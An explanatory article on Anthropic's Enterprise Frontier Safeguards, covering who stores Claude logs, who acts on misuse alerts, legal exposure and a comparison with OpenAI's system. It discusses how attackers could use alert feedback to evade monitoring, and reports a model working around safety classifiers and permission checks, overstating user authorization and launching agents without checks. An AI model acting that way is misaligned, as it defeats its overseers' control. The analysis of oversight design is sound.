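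A company in the beta can collect some numbers itself. If it gets 60 alerts in its first month and three are real, its precision is 5%. Precision doesn't show how many incidents the monitoring missed, so the company could also run drills. A colleague could use a test key from an unfamiliar network at 2 a.m. to send harmless requests that don't fit the account, and the team would see whether a Safety Case arrives and how long it takes. If none arrives, the monitoring may have missed the unusual use, or it may have correctly raised no alert because the requests were harmless.

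## Who is responsible for acting on misuse?

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer investigates suspected misuse, and Anthropic can still cut off the customer's access. This suits cases like a stolen API key, where the customer is the victim and wants the misuse to stop. It works less well when the harm falls on someone else or when the customer is the culprit. When it announced EFS, Anthropic did not mention any duty to answer an alert.

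### How the work is divided

Wells Fargo's security chief said in Anthropic's September announcement that the bank keeps its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". The bank is also responsible for acting on what the detection finds, which he didn't mention.

On the Claude Platform, the work divides roughly like this:

| Task | 30-day retention | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Store the record | Anthropic | The customer |
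| Run the monitoring | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Read flagged conversations | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff |
| Replace a stolen key or discipline an employee | The customer | The customer |
| Suspend the customer's access | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Warn an outside victim | Anthropic may know enough to do it | Probably only the customer knows enough |

Apart from storage, the main change is who reads the flagged conversations, and several other tasks depend on that. Anthropic can still suspend a customer, but if nobody at Anthropic has read the conversation, it has less evidence to distinguish a thief from an honest engineer.

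According to InfoQ (2026), teams that wanted Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock in June turned on a setting that let Amazon share data with Anthropic. Amazon's own staff later took over the misuse review from Anthropic, and under EFS the customer now does it.

### Why the customer may be the better investigator

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that regulated companies already have staff who are trained and cleared to read sensitive material. These employees can also open documents related to a conversation, such as the contract a lawyer was asking about, while an Anthropic reviewer would have only the conversation.

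The customer's knowledge of what is normal at its own company is probably an even bigger advantage, though Anthropic didn't make this argument in September. Suppose a scientist at a vaccine maker asks Claude forty questions in a week about how a flu strain spreads between ferrets. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using Claude to make a biological agent spread more easily, so an outsider would have good reason to worry. The vaccine maker's biosafety officer can find out, perhaps in ten minutes, whether the company approved such a study and whether this scientist works on it, which an outside reviewer might never learn.

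Many large companies also have insider-risk teams, which look for employees who steal data or sabotage systems. Customers told Anthropic that they had long monitored for insider risk and now wanted help monitoring AI agents. Unlike Anthropic, an insider-risk team can question an employee or take away a laptop, and it already has rules for doing so fairly.

The customer also pays for any use a thief makes of its key. At Fable 5.2's output price, 100 million tokens cost $4,000. So when a key is stolen, the customer has both the information and the motive to act.

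### When nobody investigates

A company with thirty employees may have no security team. It could hire a security firm to handle its alerts, but someone at that firm would need to read the stored conversations. Customers objected to outsiders reading their conversations, although here the company would choose the reader. For a small company without strict confidentiality rules, the ordinary 30-day retention may be safer because Anthropic's reviewers can look at flagged text.

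A short-staffed company might also have Claude sort the alerts. This could work, but Claude should rate only the alerts, not the employees, because the Usage Policy prohibits using the models to score people's trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent.

Even a company with enough staff may have reasons not to investigate an alert. If a bank confirms that a thief used its key to get at client data, it may have to tell regulators and the clients, so it may prefer to leave the alert unopened. The suspect may also be a trader who brings in a lot of money, or the executive who approved the AI project.

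But an alert is evidence that the company was warned. If a victim sues, a company that left an alert unopened for three weeks will probably look worse than one that never had monitoring. Lawyers at a regulated bank will understand this, so the bank will probably assign someone to respond to its alerts. A private startup that no regulator inspects has less to fear from ignoring them.

Customers have the least reason to investigate misuse when the victim is an outsider. Suppose a marketing company's AI agent breaks into a supplier's database to finish a report. The company gets its report on time, and the supplier bears the damage. Unless the supplier finds out, the company may gain nothing by investigating, and doing so could lead to an awkward conversation with the supplier.

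Anthropic could reduce this problem by requiring customers to acknowledge each alert within, say, five working days, and by limiting access for those who repeatedly don't. Anthropic would not need to see any conversations to do this. AWS already has a similar rule for its own inquiries on Bedrock.

### When the customer is the attacker

If a customer is itself misusing Claude, EFS sends the alert to the people responsible for the misuse. They learn that the monitoring has detected it, and they could change how they split up the work until the alerts stop. Under 30-day retention, an attacker would get much less of this feedback, because the flags go to Anthropic.

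Anthropic's eligibility check for EFS should keep out most of the throwaway accounts that criminals rely on. But a check at the start won't catch an approved company that later gets a dishonest owner, or one whose own head of security misuses Claude. An employee who controls both the storage bucket and the alerts could misuse Claude and then close the resulting case.

Fable's real-time filters still apply to dishonest customers and are probably the main protection against them. Mythos is a harder case because vetted customers get it with some of those filters removed. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, its published safety report, Anthropic also reported that the model accepted claims of authorization it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An attacker who claims permission to test a hospital's network would therefore have a slightly better chance of getting help. Mythos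 5.2 may behave differently, but a customer with fewer filters and no outside reviewer needs more vetting than an ordinary Fable customer.

A company could guard against its own insiders by sending a copy of every alert to a second group, such as its internal auditors. This costs very little and exposes no conversations, but it doesn't help if the whole company is dishonest.

### Campaigns that involve several companies

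Suppose a thief has stolen API keys from ten companies, and each company has a 30% chance of investigating its alert in time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the companies act independently:

chance that at least one company acts = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

On average, only three of the ten companies revoke their keys, and the thief keeps using the other seven companies' keys. The chance that all ten act is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. An Anthropic reviewer who recognized the thief's methods in one case could look for them in the other nine accounts and stop the whole campaign.

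The Usage Policy prohibits coordinating malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection. To enforce that rule, someone has to see the accounts together. Under EFS, Anthropic's software might be able to connect them, but no one at Anthropic would read the conversations side by side, and each customer's staff would see only their own organization's conversations.

Pogorelec supports EFS by citing the campaign against roughly 50 outside organizations. The customer whose account an attacker uses may have no connection to the targets. If the customer's staff find a list of 50 targets in the stored conversations, they have to decide whether to warn each one. A large bank has lawyers and contacts for this, but a smaller company might just revoke the key.

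Customers can help by telling Anthropic what they find. A company that catches an account thief could share the network address and the times of the attacks, without any prompts, and Anthropic could search for the same address on other accounts. Some customers may already have to report a theft. Anthropic's terms for schools require them to notify Anthropic promptly if they believe someone has compromised their account, and its older terms for businesses had the same rule. A bank should check whether its current contract does too. The rule covers stolen accounts, so a customer could still choose not to report a dishonest employee or an agent that did more than it was allowed to.

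### What can Anthropic still see and do?

Anthropic doesn't explain in its September announcement or its general documentation on data retention whether it learns that a Safety Case exists. It could easily find out, since its own software creates the cases on the Claude Platform. A record that a certain bank had four alerts in November, for example, would contain no prompts or responses, so storing it wouldn't break Anthropic's promise to keep no copies of them.

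Anthropic already enforces its Usage Policy using the classifier results it keeps for customers with Legacy zero data retention (ZDR). If it does the same under EFS, it may suspect a customer even if the customer never answers an alert.

Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation of its Usage Policy to warn a user or to slow, limit, suspend, or end their access. The policy also covers people who use Claude through a cloud provider. However, Anthropic says a block by the real-time filters doesn't by itself mean that someone broke the rules.

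Anthropic's commercial terms let the company suspend some or all of a business customer's services if it reasonably believes that the customer or any user is breaking certain rules, according to a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. A whole business could therefore lose access because of one employee's behavior.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off all 60 employees of the company Belo with a vague message about a breach of the usage policy. Belo could respond only through a Google Form.

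A company in Belo's position would be somewhat better off with EFS because it would have the stored conversations and could search them for the problem. It could also show some of them to Anthropic in an appeal. But in September Anthropic didn't promise to send a Safety Case before it suspends a customer. If Anthropic acts on classifier scores alone, the customer may not know which conversations to look at.

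Under the temporary ZDR offer, Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, so EFS customers are unlikely to have more protection from enforcement than ZDR customers.

Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, along with cases where a child may be at imminent risk of abuse. It makes no such promise in its rules on weapons or hacking. If a company learns from a Safety Case that an employee is planning a biological attack, it shouldn't assume that Anthropic has called the police or even seen the conversation.

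### Who pays if the monitoring fails?

The customer would probably bear most of the loss. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the company provides beta services "as-is" and limits its liability for them to $1,000 or the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is less. EFS is in public beta, so this limit presumably applies unless a customer has negotiated a higher one. If the monitoring misses a thief who runs up a $50,000 bill, the customer could recover at most $1,000 for that failure.

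The same terms let Anthropic store and review data from Covered Models even if it had promised the customer ZDR. Anthropic wrote this version of the terms before it announced EFS. A customer should make sure its EFS agreement overrides this clause, or its contract would still allow the human review that EFS is supposed to rule out.

### What can Amazon and Google do?

On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring and has its own enforcement powers:

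| | Anthropic | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a customer lose? | Access to Claude | Any model, or all of Bedrock | Google's AI platform or other Google Cloud services |
| Must the customer respond? | No duty mentioned in the EFS announcement | Yes, if AWS asks about its use | Yes, it has to address the behavior |
| Reports to authorities | Promised for child sexual abuse | Possible for child sexual abuse material | None mentioned in its abuse-monitoring rules |

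Google has the broadest power to act. A retailer that runs its website and stock database on Google Cloud could in principle lose both because of something an employee did with Claude. But Google Cloud describes suspension or termination as a possible response to severe or repeated abuse, or to a customer's failure to address the problem, so a company that responds promptly probably faces little risk.

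On Bedrock, AWS sends its questions to the email address on the AWS account and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. At many companies, that address belongs to whoever opened the account years ago. If nobody reads that inbox, a company could lose access even if it answers every Safety Case.

These rules describe Amazon's and Google's ordinary abuse monitoring, and neither company explains in them how it will treat an unanswered Safety Case. AWS published its rules before the beta opened. Amazon's and Google's systems could presumably count alerts, as Anthropic's could, but a customer would have to ask whether they do and whether Anthropic receives the counts.

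Google's ordinary terms are also better suited to finding campaigns that involve several companies, because Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* lets Google combine data for safety purposes. Google exempts approved ZDR projects from the addendum. If it also exempts EFS projects, it gives up the right to combine data from customers whose stolen keys would be among the most useful to attackers.

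These duties also apply to companies that buy Claude through a Google reseller. For some of these customers, the reseller must include equivalent terms in its own contract, and Google can enforce them directly.

### Does Anthropic count on its customers in its risk assessment?

Anthropic hasn't made clear who is responsible for acting on misuse. Data retention was part of its work under the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of more capable models. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The 30-day rule took effect about ten weeks later. The rule therefore probably came out of planned safety work, which supports Anthropic's statement that it didn't want the data for training.

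When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the version of the policy then in force required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", according to Anthropic's report on the release. An attacker who tries hundreds of prompts over several weeks is persistent in this sense, which helps explain why monitoring matters. Someone still has to stop the attempts that monitoring detects.

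Suppose, using invented numbers, that the monitoring detects 90% of such attackers. If Anthropic's reviewers act on 95% of the alerts, this layer stops about 86% of the attackers (0.90 × 0.95). If customers act on only half of the alerts, it stops 45% with the same software.

Customers may do better than Anthropic's reviewers, since they know their own staff and systems. Anthropic can't know whether they do unless customers tell it what they did. In its September announcement, Anthropic didn't describe any way of collecting this information or explain how customers' investigations affect its assessment of the models' risks.

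The temporary ZDR offer leaves no stored record to monitor, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider monitoring across requests essential for every customer. The offer would undermine the case for releasing Fable if that case depended on monitoring everyone. Anthropic probably relies mainly on the real-time filters and on choosing trustworthy customers, with monitoring as an additional safeguard.

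For agents that misbehave on their own, that extra layer may matter more. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic reported that monitoring of its internal use had caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, together with even rarer ones in which it launched other agents without permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At that rate, a company that gets a million responses a month could have up to 100 such cases. The company's use of the model may be much less risky than Anthropic's, but under EFS its own staff would have to judge whatever the monitoring found.

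Customers could give Anthropic the missing information without revealing any text. They could report each Safety Case as real, false or unresolved. Anthropic would then know how often customers investigate and how accurate its alerts are. A customer could lie, but one that marked every alert as false would stand out.

External reviewers may eventually be able to press for figures on what share of Safety Cases customers have investigated, and how many of those they found to be real. Since 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

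## Is this really zero data retention, and how does it compare with the alternatives?

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is zero data retention (ZDR) only in the sense that Anthropic doesn't store the prompts and responses. The customer has to store them, and automated systems read them again later. OpenAI also calls a similar system ZDR, but OpenAI also receives a brief signal when its monitoring finds a risk.

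### What could the phrase promise?

Someone who hears "zero data retention" could take it to mean any of four things. EFS delivers two of them, with exceptions:

- The provider stores nothing. This is true under EFS once the text has reached the customer's bucket.
- Nobody stores anything. This is false, because the monitoring needs a stored record.
- The provider's staff never read the text. This is true in ordinary use.
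- The provider's software never reads the text again after answering. This is false, because rereading is how the monitoring finds patterns.

Any system that looks for patterns over time has to compromise on zero data retention. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who says a system can't detect behavior across time unless it keeps some information.

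Even Legacy ZDR covers only what Anthropic stores. A bank using it can log its own prompts or keep no record at all. With EFS, the bank has to keep a record and let the monitoring read it.

This matters for contracts. A software supplier that has told its clients "our AI provider does not retain your data" can switch to EFS and still keep its word. But if it promised that "your prompts are not retained", switching would break that promise, because the supplier itself would now be storing them.

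### The dispute over the label

MindStudio's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention* sums up the criticism in its subtitle, which says companies can store their own Claude data "but Anthropic still reads it". MindStudio sells tools for building AI applications, so it isn't neutral, but the criticism is fair if "Anthropic" means Anthropic's software. It would mislead readers who imagined an employee going through their files. It also doesn't apply to Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed service, where the cloud company's software reads the data.

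Anthropic explains in its API documentation that under EFS ZDR, "not stored" means "not stored by Anthropic", and that the monitoring data goes to the customer's own storage. A customer who sees only "ZDR" in a sales presentation may not know where this data is kept.

Anthropic hasn't used the term consistently, though. In September it wrote that EFS offered "the privacy of ZDR", which is a weaker claim than calling the system ZDR. Its API documentation now calls the system ZDR, but its Covered Models page still states that zero data retention is unavailable in workspaces that can use these models. Both statements are true only if "zero data retention" includes EFS in the API documentation and means Legacy ZDR on the Covered Models page.

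Anthropic can be strict about the older meaning of ZDR. Message threads, a feature that saves developers from resending a conversation, are ineligible for ZDR even though Anthropic holds their contents in encrypted memory, never writes them to lasting storage and deletes them within an hour of the thread's last use. By that standard, it also matters how long text waits before transfer to the customer's bucket. If the wait were an hour, it would be hard to explain why EFS qualifies when threads don't.

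Calling this zero data retention is defensible, since Anthropic has always defined the term by what Anthropic stores. But the label omits the two facts a compliance officer most needs to know: that a record must exist and that someone else's software will read it.

### What can Anthropic keep anyway?

Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it, and flagged text for up to two years. Whether the two-year exception applies under EFS is unclear. Anthropic's wording gives some support to each reading:

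- **It applies.** Anthropic puts the exception under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement" and lists EFS as one of its three arrangements. The sentence covers "ZDR", and elsewhere on the same page Anthropic uses that word for both Legacy ZDR and EFS ZDR.
- **It doesn't apply.** Anthropic names only "ZDR or HIPAA arrangements" in the sentence itself (HIPAA is the US health privacy law). It repeats the exception in its lists of what Legacy ZDR and HIPAA readiness don't cover, but gives no such list for EFS. Anthropic also promises, as Pogorelec reports, that it keeps no copies after the transfer.

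The first reading is probably safer for a customer to assume, since Anthropic could keep a flagged request before sending the record on. But it would be wrong to tell a regulator that Anthropic definitely does, or definitely doesn't, keep flagged text under EFS.

Anthropic also describes the exception inconsistently. In its help article for ZDR customers, it says it stores text only "where needed to comply with law or combat misuse or harm", and the equivalent page for Claude Code has nearly the same wording. "Needed" suggests that someone has judged the text to be useful, whereas under the API documentation an automated flag is enough for Anthropic to store it.

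The threshold for a flag determines how much this matters. Suppose a company runs 10,000 Claude sessions a day. Under the ordinary 30-day rule, Anthropic would hold 300,000 sessions at any time. If it instead kept only flagged sessions, but for two years, the number would be:

sessions held = 10,000 × share flagged × 730 days

At a flag rate of 0.01%, that comes to 730 sessions. At 1%, it is 73,000, about a quarter of what the 30-day rule would keep. The two amounts are equal at a flag rate of about 4.1% (30 ÷ 730). At launch, Anthropic said only that Fable 5's real-time filters intervened in under 5% of sessions. If the actual share was above 4.1%, an exception that covered every intervention would keep more text than the 30-day rule.

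Anthropic almost certainly doesn't keep that much, because many interventions concern harmless requests. But a vaccine maker's questions about viruses are far more likely to trigger a flag than a retailer's questions about invoices, and the vaccine maker probably has more to lose if someone reads them. Such a company should ask Anthropic which flags count, who can read the flagged text and whether the customer will be told.

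The legal exception is easier to interpret, but customers can't negotiate it away. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it over copyright. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with ZDR. A court could still order a provider to start keeping a particular customer's text, and EFS wouldn't prevent that, because every prompt passes through the provider's machines.

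Under either kind of ZDR, the "zero" applies only to prompts and responses, not to classifier scores or to ordinary account and billing records.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its system on 19 August 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic announced EFS. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the same main reason as Anthropic for monitoring across requests.

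OpenAI's basic steps resemble those of EFS. The customer's text stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity of the activity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the conversation even after a flag, but the customer can share parts of it, for example in an appeal.

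OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and to publish a technical white paper. Its current documentation covers the system and refers customers to a setup guide. OpenAI distinguishes three arrangements there, and only the first keeps the ZDR label:

- **ZDR with Private Safety Processing.** The customer stores the text.
- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing.** OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs, and its staff can't review it unless the law requires them to. OpenAI previously called this "Eyes Off".
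- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI may store text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both define ZDR by whether the provider stores the text. OpenAI is clearer about the alternative, because its name for storage on its own machines includes the word "retention".

Private Retention may also keep less text than EFS. OpenAI says in its notes on one interface under this policy that it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests. Keeping only a sample exposes less text if something goes wrong, but it also makes an attack split over twenty requests easier to miss.

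OpenAI can also restrict ZDR. After giving written notice, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer and move that customer to Private Retention. It can also impose Safety Retention if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic, by contrast, excludes every customer from Legacy ZDR on a listed model unless it makes an exception. A company can check Anthropic's list before signing, but it can't know in advance whether OpenAI will later send it a notice.

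OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report, and keeps suspected images for manual review even under ZDR. Its batch, file and fine-tuning services don't qualify for ZDR because they have to store data, which is much the same reason that some Anthropic features don't qualify.

### Who receives the alert?

When the two systems were first compared, Anthropic still required every customer to accept 30-day retention. It called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Gogia said at the time that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted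 the customer to hold the case and the vendor the alert.

EFS goes further than that. The customer now holds both the stored text and the detailed alert, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it automatically receives even a category and severity level. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. That would partly fill a gap in the September announcement, which didn't describe any way for Anthropic to learn what customers had found.

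The content of these reports affects privacy as well as safety. A report that reads "Stolen key, now revoked" reveals almost nothing about the customer's work. If an analyst pasted in the conversation to explain the finding, Anthropic's staff could read the text that the bank set up its own storage to keep private.

OpenAI doesn't need to wait for a customer's report. If keys stolen from ten companies all produced a "cyberattack, high severity" signal on the same night, OpenAI could notice the cluster without reading any content, even if none of the companies had opened its alert. It would also have some warning if a customer was itself the attacker. Anthropic wouldn't get an honest report from such a customer, so it would have to rely on its classifier scores or on data about its own alerts.

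The signal can harm honest customers. A company that legally tests other firms' security might produce forty high-severity signals in a month. OpenAI would have to decide whether to suspend it without seeing the test contracts or the conversations. The company could share them to clear itself, but that would reveal its clients' secrets to OpenAI. Anthropic can also suspend customers based on classifier scores, so EFS customers face some of the same risk.

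OpenAI's design looks better in theory for catching dishonest customers. EFS may be slightly more private for a bank that wants its supplier to know as little as possible, but only if Anthropic receives less information than OpenAI does. Neither company has published detection results that would show which system catches more misuse.

### The four arrangements side by side

The table describes Claude bought directly from Anthropic and the version of OpenAI's system labeled ZDR. It leaves out the exceptions for flagged text, legal orders and suspected child abuse images.

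| | Legacy ZDR | 30-day retention | EFS ZDR | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text for monitoring? | Nobody | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the encryption keys? | There is no stored text to encrypt | Anthropic, or the customer if eligible | The customer, if it chooses to | Presumably the customer |
| Which people can read the text? | Nobody at Anthropic | A few Anthropic reviewers, mainly after a flag | Staff the customer authorizes | Staff the customer authorizes |
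| Whose software reads it later? | Nobody's | Anthropic's | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
| Who gets the alerts? | Anthropic, as scores on single requests | Anthropic | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| Are patterns across requests visible? | Only in scores and account data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Legacy ZDR is the best fit for a company that cares most about having no archive, but it means accepting a less capable Claude model. EFS and OpenAI's system both suit a company that mainly wants to keep outsiders from reading its text. A small company with no one to investigate alerts may be best off with 30-day retention.

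### What changes legally when the customer holds the logs?

Because the record is kept in the customer's account, the customer is also the obvious recipient of a legal demand for it. Under the 30-day rule, someone suing a bank could try to get recent prompts from Anthropic with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. With EFS, Anthropic should have little to hand over.

Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side in a lawsuit request documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". A file in the bank's storage bucket clearly meets that description. Text that Anthropic holds under the 30-day rule might also meet it, if the bank has a right to obtain that text. A bank with Legacy ZDR and no logs of its own could truthfully answer that no record existed.

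Because the bank receives the demand itself, its lawyers can object, narrow the request or withhold privileged conversations before handing anything over. If the demand went to Anthropic, the bank would depend on Anthropic to tell it in time to object.

Deletion also becomes more complicated. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records, and Rule 37(e) lets judges act against a party that loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps. Suppose a patient complains that a hospital's Claude-based tool gave dangerous advice. If the hospital's bucket automatically deletes everything after 30 days, its lawyers have to act quickly to keep the relevant conversations from being deleted. The logs may hurt the hospital in court, or they may show that the tool gave the right advice and a doctor ignored it.

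In September, The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies. A company therefore has to decide how long to keep the record once it is no longer needed for monitoring. Keeping it for years helps with investigations, but each extra month adds to the data that could be requested in a future lawsuit or stolen.

Authorities may also seek the record from Amazon or Google, whose machines hold the bucket. The US Stored Communications Act gives investigators ways to obtain customers' data from such providers. Moving the record out of Anthropic's hands means one fewer company could receive such a demand, but the cloud provider still could.

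The customer also becomes responsible for detecting breaches. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic promises to notify customers of breaches according to their contracts. If someone breaks into the customer's bucket, Anthropic may never know. Under the GDPR, a European company that controls the data generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

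The GDPR defines "processing" to include retrieving and consulting personal data, so software that reads personal data in a customer's bucket is processing it even if it keeps nothing. A European bank should describe the monitoring in its records and check that its contract with Anthropic allows it. The bank may also have to search the bucket when an employee or client asks for a copy of their personal data.

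It is still unclear whether these systems satisfy a particular regulator. Discussing OpenAI's system, Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik told CBINEWS that such designs could help companies meet some privacy requirements, but that their fit with the GDPR and HIPAA would depend on the details of the system and on guidance from regulators. The same caution applies to EFS.

OpenAI states the customer's responsibility more directly than Anthropic did in September. Customers that turn on zero data retention must make sure their users follow OpenAI's policies and meet any legal duties to moderate or report content themselves. Gogia thinks zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

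How much legal exposure EFS adds depends on whether a company already logs its employees' Claude conversations. Many companies do so for their own purposes, so a lawyer could already request those logs, and EFS mostly adds a second copy. The change is much bigger for a law firm that chose Legacy ZDR so that no record of its questions would exist, because using Fable 5.2 under EFS requires the firm to create and protect such a record.
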